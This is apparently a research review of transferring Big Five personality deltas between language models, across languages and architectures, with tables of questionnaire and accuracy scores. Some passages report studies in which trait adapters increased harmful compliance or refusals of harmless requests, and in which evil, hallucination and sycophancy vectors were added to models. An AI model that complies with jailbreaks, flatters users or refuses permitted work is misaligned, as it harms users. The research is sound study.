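No 2026 replication of the character or vision tests has turned up, but other groups have continued to work on personality in model weights. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained Big Five LoRA adapters for six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each adapter is in effect a compact trait delta that they could scale, reverse and combine with others. *Fusian* (2026) blends adapters saved at different points in training to reach a chosen strength of a trait, using Qwen3-14B. In both projects, the researchers mostly used each adapter on the model they had trained it for.

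Baines and colleagues partly tested transfer by training adapters on an Instruct model and adding them to averages of that model and its base. The adapters still worked in a model 25% of the way from base to Instruct, which lacks three quarters of the instruction training. Results got worse closer to the base, possibly only because models with so little instruction training couldn't answer a multiple-choice questionnaire. These findings are encouraging for transfer to targets that have lost some of the parent's training, but less informative about targets that have learned something new. The team leaves open whether an adapter would work cleanly in a model with a very different persona, a question the Beethoven experiment comes closest to answering.

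Their training method also avoids the trouble that Sun and colleagues had with subtraction. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote both the preferred and rejected replies, so the two differed mainly in the trait. The resulting high and low adapters have negative cosine similarity, meaning they point in partly opposite directions, and reversing one has much the same effect as using the other. On the impossible puzzles where Gemma 3's replies become increasingly frustrated, the reversed high-neuroticism adapter reduced the frustration about as much as the low-neuroticism one.

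Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter, which the character study lacked. They used the same procedure but told the model not to vary on any of the five dimensions. The adapter still changed how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly objected to its answer, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Personality training evidently has some effects regardless of the trait. Part of Beethoven's new sociability could therefore come from training on 10,000 friendly dialogues of any kind, and adding the low-extraversion delta to the same character would be a simple way to test this.

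Personality also affected safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, while raising it made the model refuse more harmless ones. Raising agreeableness and conscientiousness together reduced harmful replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving, with little increase in false refusals. Sun and colleagues noted that low agreeableness or high neuroticism could make a model slightly aggressive, but they didn't test its refusals. That test would be worth running when a developer makes a character ruder.

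### Code, medical and mathematics models

Nobody seems to have published a test of a Big Five delta in a model tuned for programming, medicine or mathematics. The role-playing models are a poor substitute because they have no measured skill that a delta could reduce. The safety deltas from RESTA are more encouraging, since they barely changed the scores of a programming model and a mathematics model. But Bhardwaj and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.5 and were restoring behaviour that the parent already had.

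Personality training can affect reasoning even in the parent model. Li and colleagues found that models with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion or low neuroticism did better on reasoning tasks. A high-extraversion delta might therefore make a mathematics model get a few more problems wrong. Sun and colleagues found that trait training hardly changed the parent's internal activations on mathematics problems, but they don't report how many problems the models solved.

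In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) did measure mathematical ability, using the same Llama parent and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The traits were evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made plain deltas in the usual way, and contrast deltas by subtracting a copy trained to avoid the trait from one trained to show it. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K.

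| Trait added | Llama 3.1, plain | Llama 3.1, contrast | Qwen2.5, plain | Qwen2.5, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Evil | 60.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Hallucination | 76.4 | 36.1 | 79.5 | 63.8 |
| Sycophancy | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 63.8 |

Most of the plain deltas lowered scores only slightly, but the evil one lowered Llama's by 17 points. The contrast deltas lowered scores more in three of the six cases, even though subtracting one trained copy from another should cancel whatever they have in common. Perin and colleagues chose each contrast delta's coefficient to get as much of the trait as possible while the replies stayed coherent, so smaller coefficients would probably have preserved more mathematical ability. The measured loss also depends on the test. The contrast delta for hallucination lowered Llama's score by 41 points on GSM8K but only five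 on MMLU, where the model picks from listed answers. A medical model could likewise keep its multiple-choice score and get worse at working through a case.

A domain-tuned model may also start with a different personality from its parent. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that training on text from one field can change a model's communication style without improving its reasoning. The paper's health adviser, for instance, was highly expressive but low in social assurance. A test of transfer would have to measure the medical model's personality before adding the delta, because the parent's score would be the wrong baseline.

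Perin and colleagues' own method could make transfer unnecessary. It needs no training, so a developer could in principle apply it to the descendant itself. As in SPECTRA, a difference between average activations gives a direction, *s*, here from answers that show a trait and answers that avoid it. The method scales *s* to length 1 and writes it into selected weight matrices. Any matrix *W* is a sum of simple parts, each of which picks up one input direction *v*ᵢ and passes it on with strength *σ*ᵢ. If *μ* is the average input, the edited matrix is

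*W* + *α* × *s* *q*ᵀ, where *q* = Σ sign(*μ*ᵀ*v*ᵢ) × *σ*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ.

The signs ensure that every part of *q* contributes a positive number or zero when applied to the average input, so the edit pushes the output towards *s*. The added matrix *s* *q*ᵀ has the same overall size as *W*, so *α* = 0.04 makes a change 4% as large as the original weights.

In Llama, this edit raised the evil score from 0 to 63 out of 100 and left GSM8K at 76.4%, while the plain delta raised the evil score to 96 but lost those 17 points on GSM8K. For hallucination and sycophancy, the edit produced slightly more of the trait than the plain delta and slightly lower mathematics scores. Perin and colleagues tried it only on general instruction-tuned models. A model that has learned to answer everything as Beethoven or a doctor might not respond to the prompts strongly enough to yield a usable direction.

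## How much personality survived in Korean and Chinese models

Sun and colleagues report both high-trait and low-trait scores on all five dimensions for only two of the models they added deltas to, one Korean and one Chinese. How much of each trait survived can be calculated from these scores, but not from the Beethoven and vision results. The deltas came from English dialogues, so the two models are also a test of whether a personality learned in one language appears in another.

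Sun and colleagues rebuilt the Korean model in the same way as the characters, with 0.6 for the language delta and 1.4 for the trait delta. They give no separate recipe for the Chinese model, so they presumably used the same one. They interviewed the Korean model with a Korean BFI that other researchers had validated on older people, but they don't name the Chinese version.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
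|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, high-trait delta | 4.60 | 3.38 | 4.44 | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Korean, unmodified | 4.46 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.89 | 2.58 |
| Korean, low-trait delta | 3.10 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| Chinese, high-trait delta | 4.90 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Chinese, unmodified | 3.32 | 3.20 | 2.25 | 3.11 | 1.43 |
| Chinese, low-trait delta | 3.20 | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

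Each high or low score comes from a separate model and covers only the dimension that its delta was meant to change.

### The retained range

Sun and colleagues don't calculate a retained range, but we can calculate it from their scores. For extraversion in Korean, it is (4.44 − 3.00) / (4.48 − 1.95) = 1.44 / 2.53 = 0.57. The next table gives the retained range for every trait. Its last column is the average gap in the target models divided by the average gap in the source models.

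| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in source models | 2.94 | 2.87 | 2.53 | 3.36 | 2.18 | 2.78 |
| Gap in Korean models | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| Gap in Chinese models | 1.70 | 2.56 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Retained range, Korean | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Retained range, Chinese | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

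A little under half of the gap survived in Korean and about 71% in Chinese. Both figures overstate the transfer, because the delta was applied at 1.4 times its original strength in the target models but at 1.0 in the source models. A fairer comparison would also use 1.4 in the parent. Sun and colleagues built such models but report scores for only one trait, agreeableness, which ran from 1.1 to 4.9 as the coefficient rose to 2.0. The parent's gap at 1.4 should therefore lie between 3.36 and 3.8, which puts the share of the agreeableness gap retained between 0.47 and 0.53 in Korean and between 0.53 and 0.60 in Chinese. The correction is small because agreeableness was already near both ends of the scale. It could be larger for extraversion, because the source models' scores for that trait were further from the ends.

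Some of the loss may have nothing to do with language. The high-extraversion delta raised the Chinese model's score from 2.25 to 3.75 and the English-language Beethoven model's from 2.4 to 3.9, a gain of 1.5 points in both, though this is only one pair of scores. Adding all ten deltas to a descendant trained further in English would show how much of the loss comes from changing the language and how much from further training of any kind.

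### Small and wrong-way changes

The deltas moved 18 of the 20 scores in the intended direction, though Sun and colleagues write that they changed both models' personality "in the intended direction". The high-conscientiousness delta lowered the Korean model's conscientiousness score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism delta raised the Chinese model's neuroticism score from 1.43 to 2.00. The published table marks only the other 18 changes with arrows.

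Four more scores moved in the intended direction, but by 0.15 or less. In Korean, the score rose by 0.14 for high openness and fell by 0.15 for low extraversion. In Chinese, the scores for low openness and low extraversion each fell by 0.12. The BFI has eight extraversion items, so the average falls by 0.125 if the judge rates one answer one point lower, which is enough to account for the Chinese model's entire drop in extraversion.

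The table has no error bars, so we can't tell directly whether such changes are noise. Sun and colleagues write that they ran every experiment five times, with a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, but the scores for the models with a delta seem to come from single interviews. If the judge gives whole-number ratings, a score from one interview must be a multiple of a tenth for openness (ten items), a ninth for conscientiousness and agreeableness (nine each) and an eighth for extraversion and neuroticism (eight each). Of the 20 high and low scores, 17 fit this pattern, while only about one in five averages over five interviews would fit it by chance. The unmodified models' scores are consistent with averages over five interviews. By comparison, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave each model the 44-item BFI 20 times because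 the answers vary.

The three scores that don't fit are all Korean and may come from a mistake in the table. Conscientiousness scores should be multiples of a ninth and extraversion scores multiples of an eighth, but the conscientiousness scores of 3.38 and 2.38 are eighths and the extraversion score of 4.44 is a ninth. These scores would fit if the table swapped the two dimensions' high and low scores. Conscientiousness would then be 4.44 with the high delta, 4.00 unmodified and 3.00 with the low delta, and extraversion would be 3.38, 3.15 and 2.38. No Korean score would move in the wrong direction. The retained range would become 0.50 for conscientiousness and 0.40 for extraversion, and the Korean average would stay at 0.47.

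This is an inference from rounding, and only the raw scores can confirm it. The parent's conscientiousness score of 3.65, reported elsewhere in the paper, doesn't fit either one interview or five, so the judge may sometimes have skipped an item or given a fractional rating.

### Where each model started

In the Korean model, the low-trait deltas transferred more strongly, lowering scores by 0.96 on average, while the high-trait deltas raised them by only 0.36. The pattern was reversed in the Chinese model, where the high-trait deltas raised scores by 1.65 on average and the low-trait deltas lowered them by only 0.33.

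Part of the explanation is that some scores had little room to change. The Korean model started at 4.46 for openness and could rise by at most 0.54. The Chinese model started at 1.43 for neuroticism and could fall by at most 0.43. But the Chinese model's extraversion fell by only 0.12 points when it could have fallen by 1.25, so limited room can't be the only cause.

The unmodified Chinese model also scored lower than the parent on all five dimensions, by 0.45 to 1.14 points. Frequent disclaimers about being an AI, like those the parent gave after subtraction, would produce this pattern. In that case, even the low-neuroticism delta could raise the Chinese model's neuroticism score by replacing a disclaimer with a fairly calm person's answer. Counting disclaimers in the interview transcripts before and after the addition would test this explanation.

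Weakening the language delta would have a similar effect, because the parent scores 2.57 for neuroticism. If the score changes in proportion, as in the Beethoven estimate, the Chinese model would already be at 2.57 − 0.6 × 1.14 = 1.89 before any trait delta. The low-neuroticism delta would then have raised the score by 0.11 instead of 0.57. The same estimate puts openness at 3.69, so the low-openness delta would have lowered it by 0.49 instead of 0.12. These estimates are rough, partly because the parent was interviewed in English. As with Beethoven, Sun and colleagues report no scores for a rebuilt model without a trait delta, which would show the actual starting points.

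This problem affects the retained range less. The high-trait and low-trait models share the same rebuilt starting point, so it cancels out in the difference between their scores unless one score reaches the end of the scale.

Removing 40% of the language training could also make a model worse at the language. To check this in Korean, Sun and colleagues tested the models on a version of AlpacaEval translated by a GPT model. The rebuilt Korean models scored slightly below the unmodified one, and their scores stayed about the same when the trait coefficient changed. If the trait delta were causing the drop, a stronger delta should have lowered the score further, so the missing Korean training is the likelier cause. The team reports no such check for Chinese.

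### Traits or English wording

Sun and colleagues infer from the Korean and Chinese scores that the deltas encode personality traits and not expressions specific to English. A delta that only made certain English words more likely should have no effect on a Korean answer. The inference therefore depends on whether the models answered in Korean and Chinese, and the paper doesn't report which language they used.

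The chat vector caused a drift into English, so a trait delta might do the same. The printed instructions for the judge, GPT-4o, also describe the interview as "many conversations in English", so an English answer would not conflict with them. If a Korean model with the high-extraversion delta switched to English, it could score as high as the source model without showing any extraversion in Korean. The first test is to count the answers in each language and recalculate the retained range from only the Korean and Chinese ones.

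Even if every answer was in the right language, the delta might have strengthened only a few ideas that come up often in the training dialogues, such as parties and meeting friends, which the model represents in much the same way in Korean and English. The model would then mention parties when an interviewer asks if it is sociable, but otherwise behave as before. In that case, the delta would have transferred more than English wording, but not a personality trait.

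Measuring behaviour outside the interview would help to separate the two. Sun and colleagues already count words in self-introductions, but they report the counts only for models in English. A stronger test would use ordinary requests, or a game in which an agreeable model should cooperate more often. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on interviews alone. It reports a gap between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of 2,500 of their responses. It uses human raters because a language model acting as judge may share the biases of the models it rates.

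For Korean and Chinese, those raters should be native speakers, because an answer that sounds warm or forward in a literal translation may be merely polite in the original, or rude. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the human check of GPT-4o's scores included any answers in Korean or Chinese.

Training the same trait on Korean dialogues would be another way to test whether a delta holds the trait and little else. If it does, the Korean-trained and English-trained deltas should point in similar directions and work about equally well in either language.

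Work on activations suggests that a model's persona is only partly the same across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the difference between Qwen3-32B's activations when it answers as its usual self and when it plays a role, which gave one direction for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, so most of the difference between languages isn't sampling noise. Chinese reached only 0.621, the lowest of the languages with plenty of web text.

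If Big Five traits behave like this, an English delta would push a Chinese model partly in the right direction and partly in an irrelevant one, so some loss would be normal. But the comparison is loose, because the Chinese figure comes from a model whose Chinese developer probably used an unusual amount of Chinese text, and because it describes activations, not weights. It also doesn't explain why the Chinese Llama model kept more of its traits than the Korean one.

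### Whether the tests are comparable across languages

The retained range is a gap from Korean or Chinese interviews divided by a gap from English ones. This ratio makes sense only if a point on the scale means the same in each language. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI systems with instruments made for people, defines it as items measuring the same thing across groups such as cultures or languages.

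Measurement invariance has weaker and stronger forms. Under metric invariance, a weaker form, each item is linked equally strongly to the trait in both groups, but one group may score higher on an item by a constant amount for reasons unrelated to the trait. The retained range needs only this form, because the shift cancels when we subtract the low score from the high one. Comparing the unmodified Chinese model with its English-speaking parent needs a stronger form, because a constant shift would look like a difference in personality.

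*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of tests used on people, reports that the BFI showed metric invariance across 31 countries for every dimension except neuroticism. The retained range for neuroticism in Chinese, 0.92, is the highest in the table, but it is also the result the questionnaire supports least.

Language models shift their answers between languages, sometimes by a lot. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models a large set of questionnaires in English and seven other languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum, or 0.25 to 1.01 points on a five-point scale. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4 played the same 829 people in six languages. Their average extraversion was 2.21 in Spanish, 2.26 in English and 3.25 in Turkish,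 on a scale with a maximum of 6.

Constant shifts of this kind would not affect a retained range, but the direction of the shift differs between studies. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had models rank statements in sets of three that were about equally flattering. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were less neurotic in Chinese than in other languages, which matches the low starting score of the Chinese Llama model. By contrast, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that nine newer models rated themselves less emotionally stable in Chinese than in English on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They also rated themselves less agreeable, less open and more extraverted. The two studies differ in models, questionnaires and format, so both results could be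 right for the models and tests used.

Shao and colleagues also counted the items that a model still hadn't answered after five attempts. Across all their questionnaires, these made up 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese. The share was especially high for emotional stability (27.44%) and extraversion (24.89%). A model's score can therefore differ between languages because it answers different items, even if none of its answers change. In an interview, the equivalent of an unanswered item is a disclaimer, which the judge still has to score.

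The test format matters especially for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parent of the Korean and Chinese models. When it rated itself in English, Li, Shi and colleagues scored the consistency between its answers to ordinary and reverse-worded items at 0.333 out of 1, the lowest of six models. With the ranking format it scored 0.824, on a somewhat different measure. Sun and colleagues avoided self-ratings, a sensible choice for this model.

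The most useful comparison for trait deltas is *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao et al., 2026). The study prompted GPT-5.2 to be high in a given trait, or left its personality open, and varied its role and style of expression. It generated 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them all from 1 to 5. The table gives the typical difference (root mean square) between average scores for the same set-up in the two languages. For comparison, it also gives the difference when a second judge, o3-mini, rescored the English dialogues.

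| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Japanese dialogues, same judge | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| English dialogues, two judges | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

For four of the traits, changing the language made no more difference than changing the judge. Neuroticism is again the exception. A salesperson told to be neurotic but rational came across as calmer in Japanese than in English. This kind of difference narrows the gap between high and low neuroticism scores instead of shifting both.

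Differences of this size could explain much of the loss in Chinese but not in Korean. The average gap shrank by 0.80 points in the Chinese models. If high scores came out 0.4 lower in Chinese and low scores 0.4 higher, the gap would shrink by that much even if the traits had survived completely. In Korean, the gap shrank by 1.46 points, and errors would have to exceed 0.7 at each end to explain that. Some of the Korean loss is therefore probably real, assuming that Korean and Chinese differ from English about as much as Japanese does.

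Repeating the Korean and Chinese interviews with a second translation of the BFI would require no new training and would show how much the results depend on the wording of the first. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with political questionnaires in Spanish and French, replacing the official versions with machine translations. The broad differences from English remained, but the results for individual models changed.

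A more basic objection is that the five dimensions may not be separate in language models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five dimensions were so closely correlated (0.92 or more) that they amounted to one. The first result is less of a problem here, since trait-trained models differ much more than ordinary ones. The second could change how we read the whole Korean and Chinese table, because a delta for high agreeableness might raise conscientiousness and openness just as much. What survived would then be a general tendency to give favourable answers. Checking this would require all five scores for each of the 20 models, but Sun and colleagues report only the score for the dimension each delta targeted, and may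 not have measured the others.

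## Different sizes and families: why addition fails and what has been tried

Every transfer described so far was between models of the same size that shared at least part of their training. Transfers between sizes or families would also be useful. A developer could train a personality in a small model with less compute and then move it to a large one, or move a personality from Llama to Mistral. Plain addition fails in both cases. Weight matrices of different shapes can't be added, and even when the shapes match, the delta changes weights that do something else in the new model.

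### Matrices of different shapes

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that each layer represents a token with 4,096 numbers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. One matrix in each layer's attention part, which combines information across tokens, has 4,096 × 4,096 entries in the small model and 8,192 × 8,192 in the large one. A delta from the small model therefore has values for only a quarter of the large matrix's entries, and 48 of the large model's layers have no counterpart in the small one. A delta from Llama 3.1 8B also doesn't fit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is similar in size but has 28 layers and a width of 3,584.

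Filling the gaps with zeros makes the addition possible, but the transfer still fails. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* with CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions. They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on eight classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and handwritten digits, and added each padded delta to a wider encoder. The wider encoder's average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 53.8%. When they transferred deltas from a wider encoder to a narrower one and cut off whatever didn't fit, the average fell from 62.2% to 44.7%.

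### Matching shapes, unrelated positions

Different companies pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but the two models' layers have the same shape. Both have 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward block. Llama 3 has about 0.8 billion more weights only because its vocabulary is larger (128,256 tokens against 32,000). Adding a Llama 3 trait delta to Mistral's layers therefore causes no software error, but the models' hidden units are in unrelated orders, as in any two networks pretrained separately.

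A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network then multiplies each hidden value by its output weight and adds the two products.

Model A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (3, 1). Its first unit responds only to positive inputs and its second only to negative ones. For an input of 2, the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Model B is model A with its two units swapped, so it computes the same function. Suppose fine-tuning raises A's first output weight from 3 to 4, which gives the delta (+1, 0).

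| Model | Input weights | Output weights | Output for 2 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| A + (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (4, 1) | 8 | 2 |
| B + (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) | 6 | 4 |
| B + (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 4) | 8 | 2 |

The delta strengthens A's response to positive inputs but B's response to negative ones. If positive inputs were friendly remarks and negative inputs were insults, a delta that made A respond more warmly to friendly remarks would make B react more strongly to insults. Swapping the delta's two entries before adding it, as in the last row, fixes this.

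This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. Let *W*₁ be the matrix leading into a layer of hidden units and *W*₂ the matrix leading out of it. For any matrix *P* that only reorders the units, replacing *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ leaves the computed function unchanged. With 14,336 hidden units, the number of equivalent orders has more than 53,000 digits.

A large model is unlikely to show a neat reversal like the one in the table. The delta's entries would be scattered over thousands of unrelated units and would behave much like random noise. With a small scaling coefficient, a personality interview might show no change, and with a large one the text would probably deteriorate before any trait appeared. Results from image models are consistent with this. When Son and colleagues transferred deltas at full strength between two CLIP encoders that had the same shape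 but were pretrained separately, average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 54.2%.

### Why reordering cannot fully align two models

Model B was easy to repair because it was an exact copy of A with its units in a different order. When two models are trained separately, one may develop units that the other lacks, and reordering cannot create the missing units.

Two models can also hold the same information in different forms. Suppose one model has a unit for parties and a unit for friends, while a second model has a unit for the sum of these two signals and a unit for their difference. Reordering the units can't turn the first pair into the second, but a rotation can, apart from a change of scale, because the sum and the difference are axes at 45 degrees to the original ones.

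Attention allows many changes of this kind. Each head multiplies its input by one matrix, mixes the results from different tokens, and multiplies the mixture by a second matrix. If we multiply the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by that matrix's inverse, the head's output stays the same. Nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same choice, and reorderings are a tiny fraction of the possible choices.

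Even the best reordering is hard to find. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, point out that matching all layers at once is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Researchers instead hold all layers but one fixed, find the best order for that one, and repeat. This may not find the best overall match.

Son and colleagues compared two separately pretrained CLIP encoders of the same shape. Both encoders represented largely the same images as similar, but the numbers they computed for the same image had almost no similarity position by position. Applying a rotation raised the similarity substantially. The encoders evidently organised the images in much the same way but along different axes, which is a good reason to try rotating a delta as well as reordering it.

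### Reordering a delta without any data

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues nevertheless got some benefit from reordering alone. Their method, TransFusion (May 2025), needs no data. It compares the weights of the two base models and reorders the first model's units, with the aim of making that model linearly connected to the second.

TransFusion first pairs up whole attention heads, because the units within a head work together and moving single units between heads would break the model. To choose the pairs, it compares the heads' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions and don't depend on the order of the units. Within each pair, it then finds the order of units that makes the weights most alike, and it does the same for the feed-forward units. Each part of a layer also adds its output to its own input, so the method must keep both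 in the same order. Finally, it applies these reorderings to the delta, multiplies the delta by a coefficient and adds it to the second model.

One set of reorderings serves every delta that goes between the same two models, so ten trait deltas would need only one.

On four image tasks, plain addition lowered CLIP's accuracy by 8.8 points on average, while TransFusion raised it by 2.5. With plain addition, two of the four deltas also lowered the model's score on an unrelated image test by 16 points. None of TransFusion's reordered deltas lowered it by more than half a point.

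The team ran a similar test on CLIP's text encoder, which turns text into numbers but doesn't generate text. On four language tasks, plain addition lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and TransFusion raised it by 4.6. But each task has only two possible answers, so the scores after the transfer, which were between 43% and 62%, were still close to guessing.

### Discarding entries with the wrong sign

Gradient-sign masking removes the entries of the delta that look harmful and leaves the rest where they are. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues introduced it as GradFix in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (October 2025). It requires two models of the same shape and a few labelled examples of the task.

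For each example, GradFix calculates whether raising or lowering each weight of the target model would reduce the error. The examples then vote on every weight. If *t*ᵢ is an entry of the delta and *s*ᵢ is the sign that wins the vote, the entry becomes

*α* × *t*ᵢ if *t*ᵢ has the sign *s*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

If the delta is (0.10, −0.20, 0.05) and the votes favor raising all three weights, the masked delta is (0.10, 0, 0.05) before scaling. If the votes are right, each nonzero entry moves its weight in a direction that reduces the error, at least when *α* is small.

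GradFix's language experiments transfer deltas from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, two versions of Google's text-to-text model. Most of the five tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. FLAN-T5 averaged 43.5% without a delta, the score expected from guessing, and 42.1% with plain addition. With GradFix and 50 labelled examples per class, it reached 58.5%. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 42.3%, and fine-tuning on all the data gave 89.4%.

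Google made FLAN-T5 by training T5 v1.1 further, so this pair of models does not test transfer between families. The target is a descendant of the parent checkpoint, and plain addition still failed. Adding trait deltas may fail too, since instruction tuning is one of the most common ways to make a descendant.

It is also unclear how much of GradFix's gain comes from the delta. One variant kept only the size of each entry in the delta and took every sign from the vote. On five image tasks with one example per class, it scored 64.2%, compared with 64.5% for GradFix and 54.4% without a delta. The original signs record which way the source training moved each weight, so we would expect discarding them to lower the score by more than 0.3 points. The delta does contribute something, because fine-tuning on the same examples reached only about 60%. But it may mainly determine which weights change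 most, while the labelled examples determine the direction.

### Rotating a delta

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, find a rotation by training. For each weight matrix they learn a matrix *U* and replace the delta *t* by

*U*ᵀ*tU*.

They start with a *U* that changes nothing and adjust it to reduce the target model's errors on 100 labelled images per task, with a penalty that keeps *U* close to a rotation. A rotation preserves the delta's overall size, so it can't make the delta stronger or weaker. The method needs two models of the same width, and they tested it only on image models.

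The results are good but don't show that the delta matters. Each *U* has as many entries as the square matrix it modifies, so training it could teach the model the task from scratch. Fine-tuning the target model on the same images did slightly better (72.9% against 71.9%). Kawamoto and colleagues could have checked whether the delta matters by rotating a random delta of the same size.

Theseus (February 2026) finds its rotations without training. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, run both base models on the same inputs and record what goes into and comes out of each weight matrix. Write *X*ₐ for the recorded inputs in the source model and *X*ᵦ for those in the target model, with one row for each token. The best rotation from one to the other has a known formula. First decompose the product of the two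 records as

*X*ₐᵀ*X*ᵦ = *MΣN*ᵀ,

where *M* and *N* contain matching directions in the two models and *Σ* contains the strength of each match. The rotation is *R* = *MN*ᵀ. Theseus does this once for the inputs and once for the outputs, and the transferred delta is

*R*(out)ᵀ × *t* × *R*(in).

In the two-unit models, inputs of 2 and −2 give A hidden values of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and give B hidden values of (0, 2) and (2, 0). The product of the two records has 0 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and the resulting *R* swaps the two positions. It turns the delta (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is correct. Theseus found the swap from these hidden values, without comparing any weights.

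The same formula works for models of different widths, with a rectangular *R* that places the narrower model's axes inside the wider model's space. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues also tested random deltas, a control missing from the work on trained rotations. Random deltas passed through the same rotations as the real deltas raised accuracy by less than half a point, while the real deltas raised it by 5.8 to 7.9 points. Theseus needs labels only to choose the scaling coefficient, and a coefficient of 1 worked nearly as well as the best one in a test on same-shaped models (71.2% against 73.3%).

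BiCo (May 2026), from Son and colleagues, changes how the output rotation is found. In simple gradient training, each step changes a weight matrix by

−*η* × *g*ᵀ*x*,

where *x* is the input to the matrix, *g* measures how the error would respond to a change in each output, and *η* is the size of the step. A delta is the sum of many such products. One side of it is therefore expressed in the coordinates of the inputs and the other in the coordinates of *g*. Theseus aligns both sides using activations, while BiCo uses activations for the inputs and *g* for the outputs. It gets both from a single pass through each model with 10 to 100 labelled examples, and it has no coefficient to tune.

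In a test on same-shaped encoders, aligning both the inputs and the outputs raised the score from 62.2% without a delta to 79.7%. Aligning only the outputs gave 70.5%, and aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%.

### How much of the fine-tuning they recover

The table gives average percent accuracy on image tasks. For Theseus and BiCo, the target model is wider than the source, and plain addition means padding the delta with zeros and then adding it.

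| Method | Data used | Crosses widths and depths | No delta | Plain addition | With the method | Target fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | None | No | 46.5 | 37.7 | 49.0 | Not reported |
| Trained rotation | 100 labelled images per task | No | 51.8 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 72.9, on the same images |
| GradFix | 1 labelled image per class | No | 54.4 | 54.8 | 64.5 | 94.7 |
| Theseus | 1,600 images per task | Yes | 58.8 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 90.4 |
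| BiCo | 100 labelled images per task | Yes | 57.7 | 53.8 | 76.5 | 92.9 |

The rows come from different papers, with different models and in some cases different tasks. Son and colleagues compared four of the methods on the same pair of encoders, using five labelled images per class where a method needs images. TransFusion reached 63.7%, Theseus 68.9%, GradFix 70.8% and BiCo 80.0%. For the same change of width, their version of Theseus reached 61.5% with 100 images, while the original reached 64.6% with only 32, perhaps because its developers chose the best coefficient for each task. BiCo outperforms Theseus whichever version is used.

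The choice of coefficient also explains why plain addition looks harmless in some papers and damaging in others. Researchers who choose the best coefficient for a useless delta will end up with one near zero, which barely changes the model.

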